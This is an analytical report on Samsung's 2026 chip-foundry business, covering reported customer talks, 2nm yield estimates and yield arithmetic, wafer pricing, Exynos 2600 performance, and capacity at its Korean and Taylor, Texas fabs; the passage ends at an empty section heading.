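On 9 September, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, told reporters that the company had made progress with Samsung on "joint production and research" for its next-generation chips. The next day, OpenAI Korea said Kim had been referring to the existing relationship and that it had "nothing new to announce." Yang reports both statements in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. The existing relationship included a 2025 letter of intent for Samsung to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. TSMC makes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno. Kim may have meant the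 memory, or a later chip that OpenAI wasn't ready to discuss.

### Arm, BYD and Apple

Arm licenses processor designs to most of the phone industry. The same Munhwa Ilbo report that mentioned Broadcom claims that Arm has ordered 2nm AI chips for smart devices, but the report names no product or quantity.

Chinese carmaker BYD was in talks about self-driving chips on Samsung's 4nm and 2nm processes, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report cited in *Samsung discusses autonomous-driving chip supply with BYD* (Mishra, 2026). Ten days later, 박 mentioned speculation that Samsung had already won an order. BYD has a plausible motive, because Chinese foundries can't offer comparable processes. American export controls could hinder a deal, depending on how powerful the chips are.

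钟 names Apple among the customers Samsung won in 2025. This most likely refers to Apple's August 2025 announcement that it would work with Samsung's older fab in Austin. The press linked that work to iPhone camera sensors, and it is unrelated to the shortage at 2nm and 3nm.

### What does doubling the number of 2nm projects mean?

On Samsung's earnings call of 29 October, Kang Seok-chae, a vice president of the foundry, said that it would win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. In the third quarter, it won projects from a large cloud company and from customers in AI and high-performance computing, according to *삼성전자 “파운드리 2나노 수주 과제 전년 대비 2배 이상 증가* (김 and 이, 2026). This is better evidence of new business than most of the reports above, because Samsung has more to lose from a false statement to investors than an unnamed source does. The cloud company could be Google, Amazon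 or Meta, which the press had linked to Samsung.

The count of 2nm projects is less informative. Samsung didn't give the number for either year, so the increase could have been from three projects to seven. Projects can also be tiny. At 4nm, Samsung was preparing to make a server CPU for Akeana, an American start-up whose chip was still being validated in June, according to *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture AI CPU Chips for U.S. Fabless Firm 'Akiana'* (Kim, 2026). A 2nm project that small would count as much as Tesla's AI6.

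Even a well-known customer may not need many wafers at first. If Anthropic did order 200,000 chips, each with one large die, and Samsung got 36 good dies from each wafer, the order would take about 5,600 wafers. That is two to three weeks of production at the rate Tesla's contract might reach.

The only published figure for the orders' total value is doubtful. 钟 relays a claim that Samsung's 2nm backlog had reached nearly 50 trillion won (about $36 billion) by mid-July. Tesla's contract alone would be almost half of that. The backlog supposedly also included Google's TPU, which was still under discussion in June, so the figure may include expected contracts as well as signed ones.

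Kang also expected high-performance computing to bring in more than half of foundry revenue in 2027. This forecast is more useful than the project count because it measures sales. But much of the growth could come from 4nm chips, since a 2nm project that Samsung won in 2026 will usually need at least two years to reach volume production.

### Are these companies serious, or bargaining with TSMC?

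A large customer has reason to talk to Samsung even if it never intends to order. TSMC may offer more wafers or a better price to keep its business, and the customer loses nothing if the talks are reported. Samsung also benefits from such reports, because a foundry with famous customers attracts others more easily. Google's parallel talks with Samsung and Intel fit this explanation, as does AMD's long evaluation.

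But bargaining can't fully explain why companies turned to Samsung, because pressure from customers couldn't get TSMC to produce more wafers quickly. According to TrendForce's summary of the Nikkei Asia report, Samsung was attractive because it had available capacity, even though its yields were still behind TSMC's.

Spending is better evidence of a firm order than talks are, especially spending that would be wasted if the order went to TSMC, such as on a layout for SF2, licences for Samsung versions of circuit blocks, or prototype wafers. Tesla has reportedly spent money on at least some of these. AMD's shared test run, if it took place, was a much smaller commitment. Google would be making a real commitment once its engineers began laying out the I/O die for Samsung's process, but there's no public evidence that they had. The only evidence for Amazon is that it uses Cadence's software,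 which it would need at either foundry.

Whether a company has paid for a Samsung design or only held talks matters because the reported dates for AMD, Google and Amazon all fall in 2028 or later. By then, TSMC plans to have about three times as much 2nm capacity as at the end of 2026. If that meets demand, companies that have only held talks can stay with TSMC at no cost, while those that have paid for a Samsung design will have a reason to use it.

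## Are Samsung's 2nm chips good enough?

By late September 2026, press estimates put the yield of Samsung's first 2nm process (the share of chips that work) at close to 60%, up from 20% or 30% in 2025. These estimates are mostly for small chips, and a large AI processor from the same production line would probably have a much lower yield. Samsung's first 2nm phone processor also used more power than the rival chip that TSMC makes.

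### How many of the chips work?

Neither Samsung nor TSMC publishes its process yields. Most reported figures come from unnamed sources in Korean newspapers, and other sites leave out some details when they repeat the figures.

The "above 60%" yield reported for Samsung's 2nm process in March 2026 was probably the figure for its best chip rather than an average. Asia Business Daily gave the figure without naming a chip. According to SamMobile (2026), the Korea Economic Daily reported 60% for the bitcoin-mining chips that Samsung makes for two Chinese companies, Canaan and MicroBT, and 50% for the Exynos 2600. Sohail, in *Samsung Reaches Meaningful Progress With Its 2nm GAA Process With 60% Yields*, draws on the same newspaper but puts the Exynos below 50%. TrendForce's *Samsung Pushes Advanced Nodes, Reportedly Targets 1nm by 2030* (2026) also cites the newspaper, and describes 2nm yields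 as above 60% "at the upper end."

Two weeks later, TrendForce's *Samsung 2nm Yields Reportedly at ~55%, Below Mass Production Threshold* (2026) relayed a lower estimate from another newspaper, Busan Ilbo. The estimate was a yield in the mid-50s, expected to fall to around 40% after packaging and final testing. The yield may not have dropped since March, because the mid-50s figure could be an average across several chips. The 40% is harder to explain, because it would mean that more than a quarter of the dies that passed the first test failed later, which is a lot for a phone chip. Perhaps the 40% also excludes chips that worked but were too slow or power-hungry to sell.

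The estimates then rose gradually. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* relays a ChosunBiz report of 28 September that put the yield at about 30% in mid-2025, in the 50s in January, about 55% in August and nearly 60% by late September. An earlier SamMobile article (2026) said ZDNet Korea had also reported a yield above 50% in January. In July, TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) gave a range of 50% to 60%. TechInsights examines finished chips in its own laboratory, but a working chip doesn't show how many others failed, so its estimate presumably also depends on other information.

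| Reported in 2026 | Process | Yield | Chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Samsung SF2 | Above 50% | Not specified | ZDNet Korea, via SamMobile |
| March | Samsung SF2 | 60% | Mining chips | Korea Economic Daily, via SamMobile |
| March | Samsung SF2 | 50% or slightly less | Exynos 2600 | Korea Economic Daily, via SamMobile and Sohail |
| April | Samsung SF2 | Mid-50s, or about 40% after backend processing | Not specified | Busan Ilbo, via TrendForce |
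| July | Samsung SF2 | 50% to 60% | Not specified | TechInsights |
| September | Samsung SF2 | Close to 60% | Not specified | ChosunBiz, via 鲍 |
| March and April | TSMC N2 | 60% to 70% | Not specified | SamMobile; Busan Ilbo, via TrendForce |

Samsung's 2nm yield has probably improved since 2025, but reports disagree about where it started. The Korea Economic Daily put the yield at 20% in the second half of 2025, which would mean it had tripled by March. But Sohail notes that an earlier report put it at 50% in September 2025, when the Exynos 2600 entered mass production.

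Some of the evidence for higher yields is also indirect. In July, Nam treated the tape-out of Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5 as support for the market's assumption that the yield had passed 60%, but a tape-out only means that the layout is finished. Three weeks later, Wang (2026) still listed yield among Samsung's problems in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*.

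### Why does the size of the chip matter so much?

The textbook formula from the start of the report, yield = e^(−AD), can be used to estimate a larger chip's yield from a phone chip's. If a phone chip of 1 square centimetre yields 60%, the process has about 0.51 fatal defects per square centimetre, because e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.6. At that rate, an AI chip of 4 square centimetres would yield e^(−4 × 0.51), or about 13%. This is the same as the chance that four phone chips all work, which is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

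A small difference in yield between foundries also matters more on larger chips. If TSMC's yield is 70% on the phone chip, it is 24% on the large chip. A lead of ten percentage points at phone size would then give TSMC almost twice as many good AI chips per wafer.

The rule of thumb that mass production needs a yield of about 60% means little without a die size. If an AI chip of 4 square centimetres yielded 60%, a phone chip made on the same line would yield about 88%, which is well above any estimate for Samsung or TSMC at 2nm.

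Mining chips are an even worse guide than phone chips. They tend to be small, and if a die of a quarter of a square centimetre yielded only 60%, a phone chip on the same line should yield about 13%. But the Korea Economic Daily reported a yield of around 50% for the Exynos, a phone chip. Either these mining chips are unusually large or the two yields were measured differently. One company may accept a chip with a few faulty circuits that another would reject, and a reported yield may be for the best batch, the average batch, or the chips left after final testing.

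Before the Exynos 2600 went on sale, TrendForce relayed two yields for it in a single article, around 30% overall and roughly 50% for the processor itself. TrendForce attributed the difference to the processor's smaller die. The formula would produce both numbers if the 30% described a die about 1.7 times as large as the processor's.

### How do designers get around low yields?

The 13% figure applies only if a single defect ruins the whole chip. AI processors consist mostly of many copies of the same block, so designers can include more copies than they need and switch off the faulty ones.

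Suppose 3 of the chip's 4 square centimetres hold twelve identical blocks, and the company will sell any chip on which at least ten blocks work. The remaining square centimetre holds the parts without spares, so it has to be free of defects. At 0.51 defects per square centimetre, there's an 83% chance that enough blocks work and a 60% chance that the rest of the chip does. The yield is then about 50% instead of 13%. The company gives up a sixth of the chip's potential computing power to get almost four times as many chips to sell.

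Designers can also split the processor into four dies of 1 square centimetre each, test them, and package only the good ones. Without testing, the chance that all four dies in a processor worked would again be 13%. A wafer with room for 140 large dies would hold at least 560 small ones. About 336 of those would work, enough for 84 processors, compared with 18 if each processor were a single large die.

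The savings are smaller in practice. The dies need extra circuits to communicate with one another, which take up space and use power. They also need more complex packaging, and packaging was scarce in 2026.

The formula also probably underestimates the yield of large chips. It assumes that defects are spread evenly at random, but real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies escape them than the formula predicts. A customer therefore can't work out the yield of its own AI chip from a newspaper's figure for the Exynos. It needs Samsung's defect data and, preferably, some test wafers.

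### Does Samsung's lower price make up for it?

Samsung reportedly cut the price of a 2nm wafer to $20,000, when the industry expected TSMC to charge $30,000. It did so to fill idle capacity, according to a report that TrendForce relayed. Tom's Hardware was still using the $20,000 figure in August 2026. Neither company has confirmed its price. 鲍 says TSMC gives no discount even to its large customers.

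The table shows what a working die would cost at these prices. The assumed yields for a phone chip of 1 square centimetre are 55% at Samsung and 70% at TSMC, and the assumed wafer holds 600 phone chips or 140 of the larger AI chips. The last row uses the spare blocks from the example above.

| Chip | Samsung: yield | Samsung: cost per good die | TSMC: yield | TSMC: cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
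| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 55% | $61 | 70% | $71 |
| AI chip, 4 cm², no spare blocks | 9% | About $1,560 | 24% | About $890 |
| AI chip, 4 cm², with spare blocks | 43% | About $335 | 65% | About $330 |

Samsung's phone chip costs about 15% less than TSMC's. Samsung charges $20,000 a wafer, two thirds of TSMC's $30,000, so the advantage disappears if its yield falls below about 47%, two thirds of TSMC's 70%. It also disappears if Samsung charges more than about $23,600 a wafer. Samsung told investors in July that price increases were helping its foundry, so the discount may have shrunk by then, although the increases may have applied mainly to older processes.

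Without spare blocks, the large AI chip costs about 75% more per die at Samsung than at TSMC, despite Samsung's wafer discount. The break-even die size is around 1.7 square centimetres. With spare blocks, the large chip costs almost the same at both foundries.

This comparison assumes the chip is the same size at both foundries. If Samsung's version of the phone chip were 10% larger, fewer dies would fit on a wafer and each would be more likely to have a defect. Samsung's 15% advantage would shrink to about 1%.

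For AI companies, the number of working chips probably matters more than what each one costs. If a processor sells for $20,000, an extra $670 for the silicon is easy to accept during a shortage. But without spare blocks, a Samsung wafer would produce only about 13 working chips, compared with 34 from a TSMC wafer. A customer would need about 2.6 Samsung wafers to replace each wafer it couldn't get from TSMC.

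### Who pays for the faulty chips?

Foundries normally charge by the wafer, so the customer pays for the faulty dies. A foundry with uncertain yields can offer to charge only for good dies and take on the risk itself. If Samsung agreed to sell the phone chip for $61 per good die and its yield then fell from 55% to 40%, it would take in about $14,500 from a wafer it had expected to sell for $20,000. If the yield rose to 70%, it would take in about $25,500.

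An agreement like this gives Samsung a strong incentive to improve and lowers a customer's financial risk in trying the process, but it doesn't replace the missing chips. A carmaker that needs a million processors and receives 700,000 can't sell the other 300,000 cars, even if it paid nothing for the faulty dies. Samsung hasn't disclosed which kind of pricing it agreed with Tesla.

Busan Ilbo claimed that a one-percentage-point change in yield could shift annual operating profit by hundreds of billions to trillions of won. The upper end looks exaggerated. A fab that started 50,000 wafers a month and sold them for $20,000 each would bring in $12 billion a year in revenue. If its customers paid per good die, raising the yield from 55% to 56% would add about $220 million, or roughly 300 billion won.

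### What did the Exynos 2600 show?

The Exynos 2600 is the best public evidence of what the process can do, because anyone can buy a phone that contains it. TechInsights tore down a Galaxy S26+ and confirmed that the chip has gate-all-around transistors (*Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis*, 2026).

The complaints were about power and heat. Sohail reported in Wccftech that the chip drew a peak of 30 watts while running Geekbench 6, a common speed test. A phone has no fan and can shed only a few watts of heat for long, so a chip drawing 30 watts soon has to slow down. Sohail also reported that the Galaxy S26 with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 lasts significantly longer on a charge. According to 鲍, the Exynos also used more power than the Snapdragon for the same tasks in some overseas tests, even though Samsung had added a copper part to the package that lowered its resistance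 to heat flow by 30%.

TSMC makes that Snapdragon on a 3nm process, so Samsung's 2nm chip was less efficient than a TSMC chip from the previous generation. The process may not be the only cause, because the two chips have very different designs. The Exynos has processor cores designed by Arm and a graphics unit from Samsung, whereas Qualcomm designs its own. TechInsights also points out that Samsung moved the modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network, off the main chip. This makes the main die smaller, which helps its yield, but a separate modem can use more power, which would reduce battery life even if SF2 itself were efficient.

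The 30-watt peak could also be partly due to Samsung's choice of clock speed and voltage. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and higher speeds usually need a higher voltage. If Samsung raised both by 10% to get a better benchmark score, this power would go up by about a third.

Still, there are signs that the process itself is part of the problem. According to Samsung's results for the third quarter of 2025, as reported by TrendForce, SF2 offers 5% more performance, 8% better power efficiency and 5% less area than Samsung's second-generation 3nm process. Earlier estimates were up to 12% more performance and 25% better efficiency, according to Wccftech. PC Gamer's *Samsung's next-gen 2nm node is in mass production* calls Samsung's claims "very modest," but warns that comparing processes between companies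 is tricky. TechInsights describes SF2 as more of an evolution of Samsung's 3nm process than a big step forward.

The evidence comparing Samsung's 2nm chips with TSMC's 2nm family is weaker. In June, TechNews' *三星 2 奈米仍落後台積電 N2P，Exynos 2700 以新散熱技術補強性能* (2026) cited market sources who said Samsung was behind N2P, an improved version of N2, on power, performance and area. It added that Samsung was planning new cooling technology for the next Exynos to compensate.

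Qualcomm can judge Samsung's 2nm chips much better than phone reviewers can. In April, Samsung was supplying it with prototypes of a 2nm Snapdragon for performance tests, but Qualcomm had chosen TSMC's N2P for all production of its next flagship, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6, according to a Global Economic report relayed by TrendForce. That choice counts against Samsung, although Qualcomm may have cared as much about yield and delivery as about speed. The companies were nonetheless expanding their 2nm talks in September, but hadn't settled price, yield or how to optimise the process, according to *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026).

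Samsung's own phone business seems to have doubted the chips, or at least to have had too few of them. The most expensive model, the Galaxy S26 Ultra, uses a Snapdragon worldwide. Tom's Hardware reports that the Exynos goes into only a quarter to a third of S26 phones because yields limit supply.

### Samsung's case for the second generation

Samsung's answer to the complaints about SF2 is its successor, SF2P. On its 30 July earnings call, the company said it had begun full mass production on this second-generation 2nm process, building on its experience with the first, and was steadily raising productivity, according to iNews24. It also said better yields were helping the foundry's profits. It gave no yield figures, so its statement supports press estimates that yields are improving, but not the specific numbers.

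(ChosunBiz was still describing mass production of SF2P as a target for the end of the year in late September. Samsung may have meant the first production wafers, and the newspaper chips ready to ship.)

SF2P should make chips 12% faster, 25% more power-efficient and 8% smaller than SF2, according to 鲍. Gains that large would address much of the criticism of the Exynos 2600. But earlier estimates gave the same 12% and 25% gains for SF2 over 3nm, and Samsung later reported 5% and 8%. The SF2P figures are best treated as targets until someone has tested a finished chip. The first good opportunity will be the Exynos 2700, which Samsung is developing on SF2P for the Galaxy S27.

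ChosunBiz's sources said that Samsung had shifted its engineers' focus from yield to power and heat, and in particular to keeping the variation between chips within limits customers could accept. This matters to a customer like Tesla, which has to design a robot's cooling and battery around the worst chip it's willing to install. One industry source called the work, together with the higher yield, "a meaningful sign of a rebound," but thought a real change in Samsung's position would take longer.

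Samsung's strongest claim about yield is for its 4nm process, not 2nm. On its October earnings call, it said that the 4nm base die for HBM4, its newest memory in mass production, had reached the highest yield in the foundry's history, even though production had only recently started (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). The claim is plausible and should reassure customers of the 4nm process (SF4), such as Nvidia with its Groq chip. But Samsung has been making 4nm chips for years and designed this one itself. The result shows that Samsung can eventually get a process under control, but gives little indication of how soon it will do so at 2nm.

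Samsung may be able to use its memory business to speed this up. It plans to make the base die for HBM5, a later generation of high-bandwidth memory, on its 2nm process, and expects a speed improvement of more than 50%, according to Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung's next AI memory chip leverages its 2nm process*. Tom's Hardware expects samples of custom memory with a 2nm base die in 2027. Because Samsung sells so much memory, these base dies could give its engineers a steady supply of 2nm wafers to learn from, even if the foundry doesn't win another outside customer.

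The yields reported so far may not apply to Tesla's chips at first. Samsung makes the Exynos 2600 in Hwaseong, South Korea, but plans to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. A new fab often starts with lower yields than the fab it copies, because it has to install and adjust its own machines. Liang argues that competitive yields in Taylor will decide whether Samsung can turn its large orders into a wider comeback.

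### The road to 1.4nm

Samsung plans to stay with 2nm for several more years. The versions after SF2P are SF2P+, meant for the Taylor fab in 2027, and SF2Z, also due in 2027. SF2Z moves the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. Reports disagree about which version Tesla's AI6 will use. The Korean outlet The Bell named SF2P, and Hankyung named a custom version called SF2T, while Tom's Hardware expects Samsung to equip the Taylor fab for SF2P+. The plan may have changed as AI6 was delayed.

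In 2022 Samsung promised to begin mass production at 1.4nm in 2027. The roadmap it presented at an industry conference in August 2026 put the date at 2029. The delay has some benefits for customers. Samsung has more time to refine one family of processes and reduce defects, and designers may be able to reuse more of their work from one version to the next. In October Samsung said it had agreed with some customers to develop 1.4nm test chips, which usually contain sample circuits and don't commit anyone to a product.

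TSMC expects to start risk production of its 1.4nm process, A14, in 2027 and reach volume production in 2028, according to 张. Samsung's schedule puts it only about a year behind, and Samsung hopes to follow with a 1nm process around 2030. But Samsung was also early at 3nm and had little success with it, so the dates alone are weak evidence of which foundry will have the better process.

The later date limits what Samsung can offer companies planning chips for 2028. Under its current roadmap, for example, it couldn't make the 1.4nm compute die for Google's Icefish in time, even if its 2nm yields matched TSMC's.

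## How much can Samsung produce, and when?

Customers satisfied with Samsung's yields also need it to have spare capacity. In late 2026 Samsung's 2nm capacity was probably about a fifth of TSMC's, and its 4nm lines in South Korea were full. Its new 2nm fab in Taylor, Texas, hadn't yet begun fab-wide trial runs.

### Samsung's capacity next to TSMC's

Neither Samsung nor TSMC publishes its monthly wafer capacity for each process, so all the figures below are unofficial. TSMC gives growth rates, and Samsung comments on how busy its lines are.

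| Lines | Wafers a month | Date | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 2nm, South Korea | 21,000 | End of 2026 | Estimate |
| Samsung foundry lines at Pyeongtaek, including 4nm | 30,000 | March 2026 | Press report |
| Samsung 2nm, first Taylor fab | 50,000 | Target, with production starting in 2027 | Press report |
| TSMC 2nm | 90,000 to 100,000 | End of 2026 | Estimate and press report |
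| TSMC 3nm | 180,000 | End of 2026 | Press report |

The market research firm Counterpoint Research forecast the 21,000 wafers a month, up from 8,000 in 2024, according to SemiWiki's *163% Production Surge and Major Clients Help Samsung Challenge TSMC*. DIGITIMES's *TSMC in sight* gives the same number as Samsung's own reported plan. Both sources date from late 2025, so the real figure may be different by now. The TSMC figures of 100,000 and 180,000 come from press reports of 29 April 2026, which SemiWiki also carries. In May, TSMC's Baoshan site in Hsinchu was already making 20,000 2nm wafers a month, according to an industry estimate in TrendForce's *TSMC Scales 2nm Capacity as Samsung Wins Major AI Chip Deal* (2026). That is roughly the total 2nm capacity Counterpoint expected Samsung to have by the end of the year.

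Samsung trails TSMC by more in working chips than in wafers because its yields are lower. At the yields assumed earlier for a phone chip, 55% at Samsung and 70% at TSMC, Samsung could make about a sixth as many working chips as TSMC. For an AI chip of 4 square centimetres without spare blocks, it could make about a twelfth as many.

Samsung's capacity is also small compared with the shortage. The Deutsche Bank analyst assumed in July that demand for TSMC's 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply. On that assumption, with supply at 280,000 wafers a month, customers were short by 84,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. All of Samsung's 2nm lines together would have covered 15% to 25% of that, even if every customer had had a Samsung design ready.

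Samsung couldn't simply offer these customers 3nm wafers, because under an older plan reported by TechPowerUp, it was to convert its remaining 3nm lines at Hwaseong to 2nm. For a chip designed for TSMC's N3, the realistic choices at Samsung were therefore the older 4nm process or 2nm, where yields were still a problem.

### The fab in Taylor, Texas

Samsung meant to open the Taylor fab in late 2024. That September, TechPowerUp reported that Samsung was temporarily withdrawing workers because of poor 2nm yields, and that mass production had slipped to 2026. Press reports at the time also cited a lack of committed customers, according to Tom's Hardware, and construction remained stalled into 2025. The two problems were connected, because few customers will commit to a process with low yields, and Samsung had little reason to install expensive machines before it had orders.

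The US government also cut the subsidy it had offered Samsung for the project from up to $6.4 billion to up to $4.745 billion, as Samsung narrowed its plans. The offer was made under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Texas added about $250 million in September 2025. The federal cut of roughly $1.7 billion was only about a tenth of what Tesla had by then agreed to spend, so a lack of customers had probably delayed the fab more than a lack of subsidies.

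Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of equipment at its Texas fab in April 2026, nine months after Tesla signed its contract. In September, the Korean newspaper Munhwa Ilbo expected trial operations to begin within weeks. But on 29 October Samsung said only that the fab's clean room was running and that it had started bringing in equipment, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. The latest estimate, from Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, is that trial runs across the fab will start in mid-to-late December and commercial production in 2027.

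This casts doubt on the September claim that Samsung was already making prototypes of Tesla's AI5 in Taylor. A few machines may have been working there early, but the first prototypes seem more likely to have come from a production line in Korea.

The target of 50,000 wafers a month is for the fully equipped fab. Munhwa Ilbo calls it the "initial" capacity, but a new fab normally takes a year or more to reach that level. Samsung has said it will start volume production of a new 2nm product for a large customer in the second half of 2027, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*. Samsung didn't name the customer or the fab, but Tesla's AI5 in Taylor would fit the description.

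Munhwa Ilbo's claim that Taylor is fully booked is hard to reconcile with the known contracts. Tesla's $16.5 billion contract, spread over four or five years, would fill about a fifth of the fab at $30,000 a wafer, or up to a third at $20,000. To fill the rest, Tesla would have to order several times the contract's value, as Musk has predicted it will, or Broadcom and Arm would have to order on a scale that neither has announced. Customers may well have reserved the space in a shared plan, as they probably did at TSMC's fourth Arizona fab, but that's a weaker commitment than a contract to buy the wafers.

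Samsung is also preparing a second fab on the site. According to TrendForce, Samsung plans to begin construction by the end of 2026 and mass production in 2030. It has asked equipment suppliers to get safety certificates for their tools early, although it hasn't settled the fab's detailed specifications. Taylor's mayor said in August that the foundation work was largely done (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*).

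The 2030 date is realistic. Samsung told investors in July that a new fab takes more than three and a half years from the start of construction to its first wafers (The Investor, *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals*). If construction began in December 2026, the first wafers would come in the middle of 2030. In October, Samsung was still "reviewing" additional fabs and gave no location or date. It may have meant fabs beyond the second one in Taylor, or it may not have fully committed to that one yet.

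### How the Korean lines filled up

Utilisation at Samsung's foundry rose from around 50% in late 2024 to about 80% in early 2026. On 30 April Samsung said its advanced lines were busier than ever, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung Foundry comeback takes shape* (2026). The same article still put overall utilisation in the 80% range in May.

Samsung's 4nm process filled first. Reuters reported in August that the 4nm line at Pyeongtaek had been running at full capacity since late 2025. In March, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026) had put utilisation across the Pyeongtaek lines above 90%, with Samsung's own memory business using the capacity that outside orders had not filled.

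Other processes took longer to fill. *Samsung Foundry turns to 5nm, 8nm orders as 2nm comeback takes shape* (Wang, 2026) reported that in early June, Samsung was still asking its partners to sell more 5nm and 8nm production. Two months later, Reuters' *Samsung hikes chipmaking prices by up to 15% on demand spike* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that Samsung couldn't meet all its orders from China. Demand there was strong partly because American export controls hold back Chinese foundries. The Chinese companies were willing to pay some of the steepest price increases, but Samsung had to serve its American customers and keep some capacity for its own chips.

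On 29 October, Kang Seok-chae of Samsung's foundry told investors that demand in 2027 would greatly exceed capacity across all processes at 8nm and below, and that utilisation would be above 100%. Samsung plans to expand its 8nm, 4nm and 2nm capacity in response, but didn't say by how much. The reports of unmet Chinese orders support Samsung's account, although a company that is raising prices has an incentive to say it is full.

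When foundry demand was low, Samsung decided to use a planned foundry line in its fourth Pyeongtaek fab to make DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, TechPowerUp reported. The decision was reasonable because Samsung already had idle foundry lines, and memory later became extremely profitable. But it left Samsung with fewer places to install foundry equipment quickly when customers returned.

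### What competes for 4nm wafers?

Samsung's memory business is the biggest user of the company's 4nm process. Up to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, the memory division largely made the base dies itself. In HBM4 the base die has to move more data and manage power more efficiently, so Samsung makes it on the foundry's 4nm process. *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026) reports that these dies took an estimated 50% to 60% of 4nm capacity as of August.

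This estimate and two others give a rough idea of how much capacity is left for other customers. If Samsung can process 30,000 4nm wafers a month, base dies take 15,000 to 18,000 of them and Nvidia's Groq 3 takes about 10,000. That leaves 2,000 to 5,000 for other customers, which according to DIGITIMES should include IBM, the Chinese internet company Baidu and the South Korean AI chip start-ups Rebellions and HyperAccel. Some of the 30,000 wafers may be on other processes, in which case even less is left. If production of the Groq chip rises to 15,000 wafers a month in 2027, as estimated, it and the base dies would fill all of Samsung's present 4nm capacity.

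Base dies will probably keep their priority. In March, Samsung planned to more than triple its HBM production in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* (2026). By October it had sold its entire HBM supply for 2027, and customers were asking for more. Each base die lets Samsung sell a whole stack of memory, so giving a wafer to an outside customer would mean losing the sale of many stacks.

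Samsung has responded by looking for more 4nm capacity. In September, *Samsung considers expanding 4nm capacity as HBM4 demand rises* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that the company was considering an expansion. In October, *Samsung shifts M2800 modem to 2nm, frees 4nm capacity for HBM* (Tsai, 2026) reported that Samsung would move its next phone modem to the 2nm process, mainly to free 4nm capacity for base dies.

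Samsung's base dies help with the AI shortage, because AI processors can't work without memory. Some of Samsung's competitors buy their base dies from TSMC, so by making its own, Samsung also avoids adding to the demand on TSMC. But this doesn't directly help a company that needs a manufacturer for its processor.

### Did Samsung have spare 2nm capacity?

Samsung probably had more spare capacity at 2nm than at 4nm. At its shareholder meeting in March, the foundry's head, Han Jin-man, said it was important to raise utilisation at 2nm. In October, Samsung expected utilisation of its advanced lines to improve considerably in the second half of 2027, when the large customer's new product starts. That improvement would hardly be possible if the 2nm lines were already full. Moving the modem to 2nm also makes more sense if Samsung had spare capacity there.

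Samsung's phone chips don't seem to need very much of the capacity. Ten million Exynos 2600 processors, at 330 good chips per wafer, would take about 30,000 wafers, or 2,500 a month over a year. Samsung expects to make more than twice as many of the next model, the Exynos 2700, which at the same yield would take at least 5,000 a month, or about a quarter of Counterpoint's 21,000. (The ten million is only an illustration, since Samsung hasn't published the number.)

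The small share of Galaxy S26 phones with an Exynos, however, is some evidence that Samsung may not have had much spare capacity. Tom's Hardware attributes the small share to low yields, but with plenty of spare capacity Samsung could have started more wafers to make up for the faulty chips. Perhaps the lines were still being equipped when Samsung had to decide which phones would get the chip, or the extra wafers would have cost too much.

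If Samsung had spare 2nm capacity, most AI companies couldn't use it right away, because hardly any had a chip designed for its 2nm process, SF2. One exception is Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company that plans to have Samsung make and package AI accelerators using SF2.

Samsung also needs enough engineers to help customers with their designs. By July, 2nm work had reportedly left it so short of engineers that it was considering outsourcing some or all of the back-end design (layout and timing) of the I/O die for Google's Icefish chip (Wang, 2026, *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows*). Outsourcing can add engineers faster than hiring, but those engineers also need experience with Samsung's process, which is new. A large customer like Google can probably get the help it needs, but a start-up arriving at the same time may have to wait.

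### How long would a new customer have to wait?

The table gives a fast and a slow schedule for a hypothetical company that had a finished TSMC design and decided in March 2026 to have Samsung make the chip as well. The durations are rough assumptions rather than figures from Samsung.

| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Layout for Samsung's process, with test chips for new circuit blocks | 12 months, to March 2027 | 18 months, to September 2027 |
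| Prototypes, testing and approval | 6 months, to September 2027 | 12 months, to September 2028 |
| Increase to large volume | 6 months, to March 2028 | 12 months, to September 2029 |

The slow schedule allows time to correct one serious error in the prototypes. Wafers take about three months to process, so even a small correction can take half a year, including the time to find the fault, change the masks and test the new chips.

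A company designing a chip from scratch would need perhaps another year to decide what the chip should do and write the code for it. It would then reach large volumes between 2029 and 2030, a timeline close to the three to five years that TSMC's management gave for design and ramp-up together.

The Groq 3 is a useful check on these numbers. Groq announced in August 2023 that it had chosen Samsung, and Nvidia announced full mass production three years later, in August 2026. Han told reporters in March that Samsung's engineers had helped directly with the design. The 4nm process was already mature, but the version Groq uses, SF4X, launched only in 2025, which may explain some of the wait.

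Tesla's AI5 seems to be moving faster. The press was reporting Samsung's role in October 2025, and Musk expects high-volume production around the middle of 2027, less than two years later. But Tesla was already designing the chip for TSMC, and had probably chosen Samsung before the press reported it. The reported plans of AMD, Google and Amazon also fit the schedule, since they were in talks in 2026 for production in 2028.

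### How much relief could Samsung bring?

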